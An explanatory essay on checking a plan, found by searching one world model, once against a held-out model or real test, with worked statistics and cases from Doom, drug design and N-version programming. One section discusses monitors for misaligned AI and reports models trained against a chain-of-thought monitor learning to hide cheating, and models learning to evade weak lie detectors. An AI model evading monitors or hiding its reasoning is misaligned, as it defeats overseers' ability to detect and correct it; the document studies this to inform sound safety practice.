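# Checking a plan once against a secret, held-out world model

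## Searching one world model and checking the plan against another

A held-out check is a safeguard for systems that choose what to do by searching a model of the world. The system can search one model without limit. The finished plan then goes to a second model or a real test, which the system could not access during the search and which returns a single yes or no. Statisticians similarly hold back part of their data to test a fitted model. The worry with plans is that the search may choose one that scores well only because the model is wrong about it.

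A world model predicts what would happen if someone carried out a plan. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to estimate how the outside world will change in response to actions the robot might take. A hand-written physics simulator can qualify, and so can a neural network whose predictions are strings of numbers that people can't interpret. An object detector doesn't qualify because it describes only the present, and a reward model doesn't because it rates outcomes without predicting them.

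A plan here can be a fixed sequence of actions, a policy (a rule that picks each action in response to events), a design or a program. The searcher is the person or program that looks for a plan that scores well, and the search model is the world model that the searcher may query freely. The checker is the held-out model or real test, which the searcher cannot query. It gives a yes-or-no verdict, without a score or reasons. An exploit is a plan that a model rates as good because of an error in that model.

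*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people use world models to compare candidate actions, train policies on imagined experience and evaluate policies from other sources. The first two uses are forms of search, and the third is checking. An evaluation's value as evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it evaluates. A model that suits either search or checking may not suit the other. The robotics survey by Wang and colleagues warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them.

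### The monsters that never fired

The best-known exploit of a world model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task was a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside the predicted game.

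In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move to put it out. These moves don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. A controller being optimized ends up in situations unlike those in the training recordings, where the model's predictions are poor. Their controller could also read the model's internal state, which is a bit like playing with access to the game engine's memory.

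They then varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are, and trained a controller at each value.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with almost perfect scores inside the model did worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. Nobody could have picked the good controllers from the scores inside the model (middle column), because the worst players scored highest there. The real-game scores (right-hand column) provide a held-out check, and both of those controllers fall below the mark of 750.

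The fault was in the world model, so *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, lists the case under flaws in the environment. Staying alive was the right goal, and stating it more carefully would have changed nothing.

### Why a better model does not settle it

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026), first posted in May 2026, proved that exploits are not limited to small models like the one used by the early Doom agent. The paper's definition compares how two models of the world's response to actions, one of which may be the real world, rank two policies, A and B. The pair of models is exploitable if one ranks A strictly above B while the other ranks B strictly above A. A model can therefore get every number wrong and still pass this test if it keeps the ranking, while a nearly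 accurate model fails if its small errors reverse the ranking.

The main theorem excludes two trivial cases, one where a model values every policy equally and one where the two models rank all policies alike. Every other pair of models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an "open subset", which roughly means that the set contains a policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change helps under one model and hurts under the other, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists for any policy, the two models must rank all policies alike, which is one of the excluded cases. The result also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, so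 it applies even to good policies.

What can a designer still have? Bhamidipaty and colleagues relax the definition and ignore reversals unless both models prefer their own favourite by more than a tolerance ε. That yields a "safe horizon", the longest planning horizon at which no larger reversal can occur:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count after discounting. The model error δ is the largest difference, across all states and actions, between the probabilities the two models give to any event on the next step. With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps, about nine times as many, at the same tolerance requires an error of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the original.

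The result covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions. The formula also assumes the worst case, so it is often too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, it requires a tolerance of 5.58 at a horizon of ten steps even though the two models rank every policy identically. More importantly, the theorem proves that a reversed pair exists but gives no estimate of how often a search will find one.

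Exploitation of the world model is common but not universal. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) took world models that other groups had released and executed the planner's current plan after every round of search. On a navigation task called Wall, the share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none.

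Bad plans are also hard to detect using the model's own predicted cost. On Wall, that cost scored 0.51 at telling failed plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Tian and colleagues penalize plans whose actions don't match those a small network infers from the predicted states. This takes very little computing time and raises success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76, but about a quarter of the final plans still fail.

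Choosing the search model with the best forecasting record does not solve the problem either. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, 2026) trained models on merchants' price and promotion plans and tested them on kinds of plan absent from the training data. Where merchants had timed their promotions for busy weeks, the versions of one world model that forecast better tended to do worse on new plans, with a correlation between the two errors as low as −0.69.

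### The protocol

The remedy is to check the plan against evidence that the search never used. The order of the steps matters because each one prevents a particular kind of cheating, deliberate or not.

1. Split the evidence. Before any search begins, set aside the data that will go into the checker. This keeps the checker free of the accidents in the search model's data. The split has to follow the way the data hang together. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI-written clinical notes, split its material by consultation, since two pairs of notes from one consultation share a transcript and a list of facts.

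2. Build the two models separately, with different methods and different people where the budget allows. This makes it less likely that one mistake gets past both. On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the exploits to faulty labels: the stored positions recorded half the movement visible in the images. A checker trained on the same files would presumably have learned the same mistake.

3. Fix the pass mark. Write down what counts as passing before anyone has seen a plan, so that nobody can lower the bar for a favourite. In *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a comparison of planners for world models, the researchers tuned the standard planners on four scenes, compared the winners on four others and kept a further sixteen for a final test against a criterion set in advance. One of the tuned winners solved none of its four new scenes.

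4. Search. The searcher queries the search model without limit and receives nothing from the checker. This prevents the searcher from fitting the plan to the checker's errors.

5. Freeze the plan. The searcher hands over the finished plan, and nobody edits it afterwards. Otherwise the checker could approve one plan and the operator run another. Freezing a policy means freezing the rule and not the actions, so the policy can still react to events. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) draws the line in the same place for an agent that verifies images: its instructions stay fixed during the test, while its notes on the current image may change.

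6. Consult the checker once. A single question prevents the searcher from learning the checker by trial and error. It has to go to the checker and not back to the search model. *Tycho* (2026), a game-playing system that writes its world models as programs, replays each candidate plan in the program that produced it, and its developers are clear that this shows only internal consistency.

7. Accept the plan or fall back. The fallback is whatever runs, or does not run, when no plan has passed: last month's plan, a safe stop, a human decision. Choosing it in advance takes away the excuse for asking the checker again. Acceptance is a modest verdict too. *Optimal Data Split Methodology for Model Validation* (2011), on testing engineering models against held-out data, allows only the conclusion that a model which passes is "not invalidated".

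### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict can go wrong in two directions, and they cost different things.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is good | Correct acceptance | False rejection: a good plan goes to waste and the fallback runs |
| Plan is bad | False acceptance: a bad plan goes ahead | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad plans reaching the checker that it passes. The false rejection rate is the share of good plans that it turns away. One can look fine while the other is terrible. In the clinical-notes study, one automated checker flagged 21 of 131 faulty notes and raised false alarms on 4 of 47 sound ones. That is a false rejection rate of 8.5%, which sounds respectable, next to a false acceptance rate of 84%. A check that seldom bothers anyone may just be waving everything through. (Neither rate alone gives the probability that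 an accepted plan is good, since that also depends on how many good plans the searcher produces.)

The words "reaching the checker" in the definition matter because the bad plans a search produces are the ones that already look good to the search model. A false acceptance rate measured on obviously bad plans may therefore be far too low.

Real tests also make both kinds of error. The Doom controller trained at temperature 1.30 averaged three points above the passing mark of 750 over 100 games. Its scores varied by about 269 from game to game, which makes that average uncertain by about 27, so the controller could easily have failed on another 100 games.

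### What can undo the check

The most obvious danger is that the search model and the checker make the same mistake about a plan. A plan that exploits the mistake then passes the check, which raises confidence in the plan without providing evidence that it works.

Repeated use of the checker is easier to miss. Someone who picks temperature 1.15 because it has the highest score in the right-hand column of the Doom table has consulted the real game five times rather than once. Each resubmission after a rejection gives the search a little information about the checker, and after enough resubmissions the searcher is optimizing against the checker as well.

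The check also fails if the held-out model leaks, because a searcher with a copy can optimize against it. The theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues applies to any imperfect model, so the held-out model is in principle no less exploitable than the one the searcher started with. It offers protection only because the searcher has never optimized against it. Relying on this kind of secrecy fits poorly with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay safe when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public.

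## What a single held-out check shows

When a finished plan is first checked, the search model's errors have already influenced which plan was chosen, but the checker's errors have not.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a searcher scores 1,000 plans that all have a true value of zero. Each score has an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher keeps the plan with the highest score. On average that score is about 3.2, and all of it is error.

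The overrating grows slowly as the search covers more plans. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on Gwern.net, give an average top score of 1.5 for 10 worthless plans and 2.5 for 100. Going from a thousand plans to a million adds only about 1.6.

A held-out check scores the winner again, with a new error independent of the first. The two scores are v + e₁ and v + e₂, where v is the plan's true value. The searcher chose the plan because v + e₁ was high, so e₁ is probably well above zero. The choice didn't depend on e₂, which still averages zero, so the new score is right on average. A single new score can still easily be off by 1 in either direction. But if the pass mark is 2, the winner's first score clears it almost every time, while the new score of a worthless plan clears it only about 2.3% of the time.

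Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of each option and take the highest. In their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, there are only three options, each with a true value of zero, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected the paper's simulation figures.

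Someone who tries enough trading strategies on past prices will find one with an excellent record, even if none has any merit. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to evolve trading programs, compares its search results with the best result luck alone would produce, then tests the chosen strategy on a separate period. This second test removes the luck of the first period. But both periods use the same trading simulation, so the test would not catch a mistake in it.

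In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) proved that no formula can correct the overrating in general without a new score. In their setting, a noisy judge scores every candidate K times and the searcher picks the one with the highest average. No formula based only on those scores gives the winner's expected value correctly, on average, for every pattern of noise. The proof uses two candidates with yes-or-no scores. The average result of any such formula is a polynomial of degree at most K in each candidate's true success rate, but the winner's expected value has degree K + 1, so the two must differ at some success rates. One fresh score of the winner, which would be the 1,001st score in the example above, is enough to give an estimate that is correct on average.

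Holding evidence back has a drawback when evidence is scarce. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies experiments that compare several treatments to find the best one for a manager to adopt. Choosing on one part of the data and estimating on the other removes the overrating, but it leaves less data for each step, so the estimate is less precise and the choice is more likely to be wrong. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected score did best when the treatments differed a lot, and a version of data splitting did best when they were similar.

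Berman and colleagues also separate the overrating from "regret", the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. With 1,000 worthless plans, the overrating is 3.2, but the regret is zero because there was no better plan to find. The check is evidence about the submitted plan's value, so a plan can pass even if the searcher overlooked a much better one.

### The probability that an accepted plan is good

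A yes-or-no verdict calls for a slightly different calculation. Let g be the share of good plans among those that reach the checker, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. Of all submitted plans, a share g(1 − r) is good and passes, and a share (1 − g)a is bad and passes. The probability that an accepted plan is good is therefore

P(good | accepted) = g(1 − r) / [g(1 − r) + (1 − g)a]

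This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds. The odds that an accepted plan is good are the odds before the check, g/(1 − g), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (1 − r)/a. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a good plan is to pass than a bad one.

In 2025, Matt MacDermott applied the rule to tests for misaligned AI models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on whether to train AI models against automated monitors of their behaviour and written reasoning, summarizes his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

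So a test that is right 90% of the time raises the probability fivefold and still leaves a coin toss. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Good plans among those submitted | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Probability that an accepted plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
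| 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |

The fourth row uses the error rates of the automated checker that passed 84% of faulty clinical notes. Its approval would raise the probability only from 10% to 11%, so it's hardly worth running. The last row uses a weak case that MacDermott concedes, in which 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. (The 90% and 45% are one pair of rates with that ratio.) Passing raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

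When good plans are rare, the false acceptance rate matters far more than the false rejection rate. In MacDermott's main case, eliminating every false rejection would raise the probability that an accepted plan is good from 50% to 53%, while cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 91%.

The formula also needs a value for g, which is often a guess. For a first submission, a developer who can't tell whether the list of ideas is mostly good or mostly bad can use the average of those possibilities and get the right answer. This stops working after a rejection, because the rejection is itself a sign that the list is poor.

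### Training against the test or saving it for the end

MacDermott's main argument is that using the test during training can make it useless. Suppose the test is easy to fool, so that every misaligned model that fails would pass after a small change to its internal numbers. If the developer penalizes models for failing the test during training, training will probably make that change. The misaligned models will then pass while still being misaligned, so the test will no longer separate them from aligned models, and the probability that a passing model is aligned will drop back to about 10%.

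If the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and trains another from a new idea on the list, nothing pushes the models toward the test's blind spots. The 50% stands. (This procedure can use the test several times, which is safe only if the rejections have no influence on what comes next.)

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers on the street to translate a sentence works quite well as a test, but not if a poster has already announced the sentence and the prize, because anyone can then look up the translation beforehand.

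A reply to MacDermott disputes that the line between training and validation is this sharp. Bayes' rule applies either way, and training against a test usually lowers the likelihood ratio but may also raise the share of aligned models. If training makes the test useless but raises that share from 10% to 60%, the developer is better off than with the 50% from the saved test. The closeness of failing and passing models doesn't settle the matter either, since the direction of training also depends on everything else it rewards.

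Models trained against a monitor sometimes learn to evade it, but not always. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor of its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. In another experiment, the research group FAR trained models against lie detectors. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time, but when it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

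The reply's arithmetic is correct, and a developer with a strong detector might reasonably train on it, but would then have trouble finding out whether the training worked. The developer can try to measure the starting share and error rates behind the 50%, but the 60% is a hope about the effect of training, and training on the detector used up the test that could have confirmed it. The essay proposes training on some detectors and keeping others for evaluation. It also treats being held out as a matter of degree, because a detector that fails in the same cases as the ones used in training provides little extra evidence.

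Someone with two world models faces the same choice. Searching both at once may well produce better plans, but then neither model can serve as the held-out check.

### Measuring the checker on plans that won a search

The false acceptance rate in these calculations has to be measured on bad plans that a search selected as best. Ordinary plans are much easier to collect, but a checker's record on them can be almost irrelevant.

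*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example in which the plan is a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to its maximum of 1 at a dose of, say, 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from random doses. The line has a slope of 0.995 and fits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. The searcher then picks the dose with the highest predicted benefit, which is 1. The model predicts a benefit of 0.995 at that dose, but the true benefit is zero.

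The checker is a second line fitted to fresh data, and a dose is good if its benefit is at least half the maximum. About half of all random doses are bad, and the checker passes only 1% of those, the ones above 0.995. But the searcher always submits a dose of 1, which is bad and always passes. The false acceptance rate is therefore 1% on random doses and 100% on the doses the searcher submits. Fresh data doesn't help because the two lines are identical and share the same error.

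Bastani and colleagues found the same problem in a much more realistic setting. They simulated assigning refugees to cities, under conditions where no assignment could beat a random one at getting people into work. When they evaluated the optimized assignments with a model, they still found apparent gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had relied on the same kind of evaluation and reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real, and one of the groups behind the studies has since established real gains without relying on a model.

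Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. All but two used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 used the same model they had used to optimize it. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, which keeps chance patterns in the training data from biasing the evaluation but doesn't correct errors that both models make.

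Automated judges of AI-written text have a similar weakness. Reward models, which predict how good an answer is, learn from typical answers, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes in its theory that they are accurate only on such answers. A judge can also agree well with the truth overall and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the best of four answers to a question is worth 0.90 and a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that ties all four does no better than a random pick, even if it is very good at telling easy questions from hard ones.

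Plans that won a search are also harder to judge for a more innocent reason. A good search removes the obviously bad plans, so the bad ones that remain are often near misses. Suppose the checker's error has a standard deviation of 1 and a plan needs a value of 2 to count as good. A worthless plan, with a true value of 0, passes 2.3% of the time, but a plan with a true value of 1.5 passes 31% of the time. Accepting the near miss does less damage, so it's worth recording how bad the accepted plans were as well as how many there were.

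To measure what share of the search's bad plans the checker passes, a developer has to run the search many times, collect the plans it would have submitted, and find out which are bad. Finding that out takes real tests, so the developer could arguably use those tests as the checker instead.

### A second model or a real test

A real test uses the true dynamics, so it has no modelling error for a plan to exploit. The trick the Doom controller used to stop simulated monsters from firing did not work in the real game. But real tests are expensive and cover few conditions.

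Even a perfect record in a real test proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a plan fails with probability q on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a q of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

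Under the rule, strong safety claims require many clean trials. Bringing the limit down to one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. The rule also applies to testing the checker. To show with the same confidence that a checker passes no more than about 1% of bad plans, a developer needs around 300 bad plans that a search selected, and the checker has to reject every one.

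The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that trying to be cautious by using such limits in later decisions can backfire, and it recommends combining the trial results with other knowledge. When there are no failures to count, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, 300 clean trials leave an expected rate of 1 in 302. Another standard "neutral" assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1 in 602.

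All of this requires trials that are independent and typical of the conditions in which the plan will run. If the question is how a delivery robot copes with ice, 300 runs in one dry car park are closer to one trial than to 300. Even when conditions are sampled at random, 300 trials will miss an event that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs about 74% of the time.

A model can test a plan in far more conditions than real trials can, running it through ice, floods and sensor failures thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. But running the model more often doesn't make it more accurate. A million simulated runs without a failure put the failure rate inside the model below about 3 in a million, and the real rate could still be 10%. The model is probably the better check when rare conditions are the main worry and its physics are well understood. If the worry is that the search has found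 an exploit, a few dozen real trials may be more informative than any number of simulated ones.

Past records can sometimes replace a new trial. If a past experiment assigned people to options at random, an analyst can keep only the people whose assignment matches what the new plan would have chosen, and weight each one by one divided by the probability of that assignment. Bastani and colleagues call this method the gold standard for random assignments, as long as the plan was chosen without using these records. The result is right on average for any plan, but it can be very noisy. For example, if 1,000 refugees were each assigned at random to one of ten equally likely cities, only about 100 would match the plan.

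A model can reduce that noise without bringing back the bias. The analyst takes the model's prediction for the plan and adds the model's average error, measured on the matching real cases with the same weights. A bad model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The correction needs matching cases, and if a plan is unlike anything people have tried before, the only way to get one is to run a new real trial.

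## When the two models make the same mistakes

Keeping a checker away from the search does nothing about errors that the two models already have in common. Models built from the same data, on the same assumptions or with the same architecture often go wrong in the same places. A plan that exploits one may then exploit the other, even though nobody ever queried it. (Images altered to fool one classifier often fool another, probably for this reason.)

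### How correlation raises the false acceptance rate

Take a large pool of bad plans. The search model wrongly rates a share a of them as good, and the checker wrongly passes a share b. If the two mistakes were independent, both models would be wrong about a share ab. With a correlation of r between the mistakes, the share is

P(both wrong) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each mistake scores 1 and each correct judgement scores 0, the covariance of the two models' scores is P(both wrong) − ab, and their standard deviations are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations.

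The searcher submits a bad plan only when the search model has wrongly passed it, so the checker's error rate on submitted bad plans is P(both wrong) divided by a. If each model wrongly passes 5% of bad plans and r is 0.3, then P(both wrong) is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or 1.675%. Dividing by 5% shows that the checker passes about 34% of the bad plans submitted to it, compared with 5% of bad plans in general.

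The table shows other correlations for the same two error rates. Its last column assumes that 10% of submitted plans are good and that 90% of good plans pass.

| Correlation r | Bad plans passed, among those that fooled the search model | Probability that an accepted plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 11% |

A correlation of 0.3 would count as weak in many fields, yet here it's enough to turn a useful check into a poor one.

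Lowering the correlation r between the two models' mistakes can help as much as making the checker far more accurate. At r = 0.3, a checker that passes 5% of bad plans in general passes 34% of those that fooled the search model. A checker that passes only 1% of bad plans in general reduces that to 14%, and keeping the 5% checker but lowering r to 0.1 does about as well. At r = 0.1, even a checker that passes 10% of bad plans in general would pass only 23% of those that fooled the search model, fewer than the 5% checker passes at r = 0.3.

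The formula averages over all the plans that fool the search model, but a search tends to find the ones where that model's error is largest. If the largest errors are also the ones the two models most often share, the real rate will be higher than the formula's average.

### Three models of the same molecules

In computer-aided drug design, the plan is a molecule and the search model predicts whether it will act on a target protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, examined whether such a search exploits quirks of the model that guides it. They took three small sets of molecules with recorded activity from ChEMBL, a public database, one for each of three proteins: EGFR (842 molecules, 40 active), JAK2 (667 molecules, 140 active) and DRD2 (842 molecules, 59 active).

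They split each set at random into two halves with the same share of active molecules and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that predict "active".

| Model | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization model | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Reveals errors peculiar to one training run |
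| Data control | Second half | Reveals errors peculiar to one half of the data |

The three models were about equally accurate, and practitioners usually treat such models as interchangeable. Renz and colleagues then ran three search algorithms: one mutates and recombines molecules, another writes them as text, and the third moves a swarm of points through a numerical map of possible molecules. Each algorithm searched for molecules that the optimization model scored highly, with no feedback from the two control models.

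As the search went on, the optimization score kept climbing while the control scores lagged behind, and sometimes they even fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting features that only the optimization model rewarded. They suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. (That rule consults the controls throughout the search, so they can no longer serve as a held-out check on the final molecule.)

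### The models disagreed before the search began

In 2022, a team mostly from the drug company Sanofi published a reply pointing out that a lagging control score is a sign of exploitation only if the models agree about ordinary high-scoring molecules. The original experiment was based on the assumption that they did. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this agreement, because the accuracy measure used shows how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones, and two models can do that equally well while giving the same molecule very different scores.

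The team set aside 10% of each dataset, rebuilt the three models from the rest and scored the set-aside molecules with all of them. Very few of those molecules had high scores, so the team expanded the set tenfold with close chemical variants. It didn't need to know whether the variants were active, because it was only comparing the models with each other.

The optimization model and the data control already disagreed about the molecules with the highest optimization scores. Their scores for these molecules differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all three datasets. On EGFR, the best set-aside molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimization model and below 0.2 with the data control. A search that found more molecules like these would produce the same gap without exploiting anything.

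The team then used the set-aside molecules to estimate the control score expected for each optimization score, with a range that should contain 95% of cases. Control scores during the search did not fall below that range.

To fix this, the team tried to make the models' predictions agree before searching. For a fourth protein, ALDH1, it took 173 molecules with a common core, matched 128 of them into 64 similar pairs, and put one molecule from each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, it kept the original data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. Both changes make a forest less sensitive to chance patterns. It also started the searches from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample of ChEMBL. The gap between optimization and control scores largely disappeared.

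This is a convincing criticism of the original inference, but, as the team acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the searches exploited nothing. With so few active molecules, the 95% range is probably wide enough to hide a fair amount of exploitation. The remedy, matching the two halves, is also of limited use to anyone who wants a checker, because it removes disagreement due to noise but leaves any error that both halves contain. In the new tests, the control scores kept up with the optimization score, yet some of the final molecules were chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. Neither experiment measured the molecules' real activity, so neither can show which model was right.

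### Reading a rejection, and reading a pass

A rejection doesn't prove that the search found an exploit, because the two models may make different predictions about plans of that kind, and the checker's predictions may be the wrong ones.

To find out whether the search has exploited errors in the search model, the operator can run the checker on plans that no search produced but that the search model rates about as highly. If the checker rejects 60% of these plans and 60% of the search's winners, the search has not increased the disagreement between the models. If it rejects 20% of these plans and 60% of the winners, the search has probably found errors that the checker doesn't share. The operator has to keep these results from the searcher. The comparison is hardest to make after a long search, when it matters most, because ordinary plans rarely score as high as the winner.

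If the rejected plan was an exploit, discarding it and searching again may work. If the models often disagree about ordinary plans, another search will probably lead to the same kind of rejection, and it is better to improve the models.

A plan can also pass when it shouldn't, because two models agree when they make the same mistake as well as when both are right. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied how much reward models had in common. They trained five language models from scratch on the same text collection, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

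Researchers used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored that answer with the other reward models. Those trained from the same parent language model as the one that picked it gave it higher scores than those with a different parent. A checker that shares a parent with the search model therefore overrates what the search finds, even if its final training used a different seed.

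Building the reward models from different base models didn't remove the problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that worked on every reward model they had, such as a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Assistants trained against several reward models at once still overused formulaic answer formats because all the reward models were biased toward them.

### Programs written apart

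Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output when the versions disagree. This should make the system highly reliable if the versions fail independently. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's slat and flap control ran two separately written programs and disconnected if they disagreed.

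Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted 28th version.

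Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

The counts for single pairs are worse than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them, though it failed on only 936 of the million cases overall. As a check on version 8, version 20 would be wrong on 0.09% of all cases but on 100% of the cases where version 8 was wrong. With the roles reversed, version 8 would miss 35% of version 20's failures. The correlation is about 0.59 either way, so the formula's division by a matters.

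Each program produced 241 outputs per case, and an error in any of them counted as a failure, so two versions that failed on the same case did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson blamed these shared faults on difficult parts of the problem, not on the specification, which had already been refined in an earlier experiment. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases.

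Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The finding held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

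Using different programming languages did surprisingly little to prevent shared mistakes. Of 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

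Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio only 419 times. Voting eliminated the failures unique to one very bad program but barely reduced those caused by the shared mistake. A second model should help a search in much the same way, by catching errors that only the search model makes.

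### How often AI models are wrong together

In most recent measurements, the correlation between modern language models' errors is well above the 0.3 used in the worked example. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, measured the same way as r in the formula, was 0.39. Each model was wrong about 32% of the time, but when one was wrong, a second model was wrong on the same question about 59% of the time.

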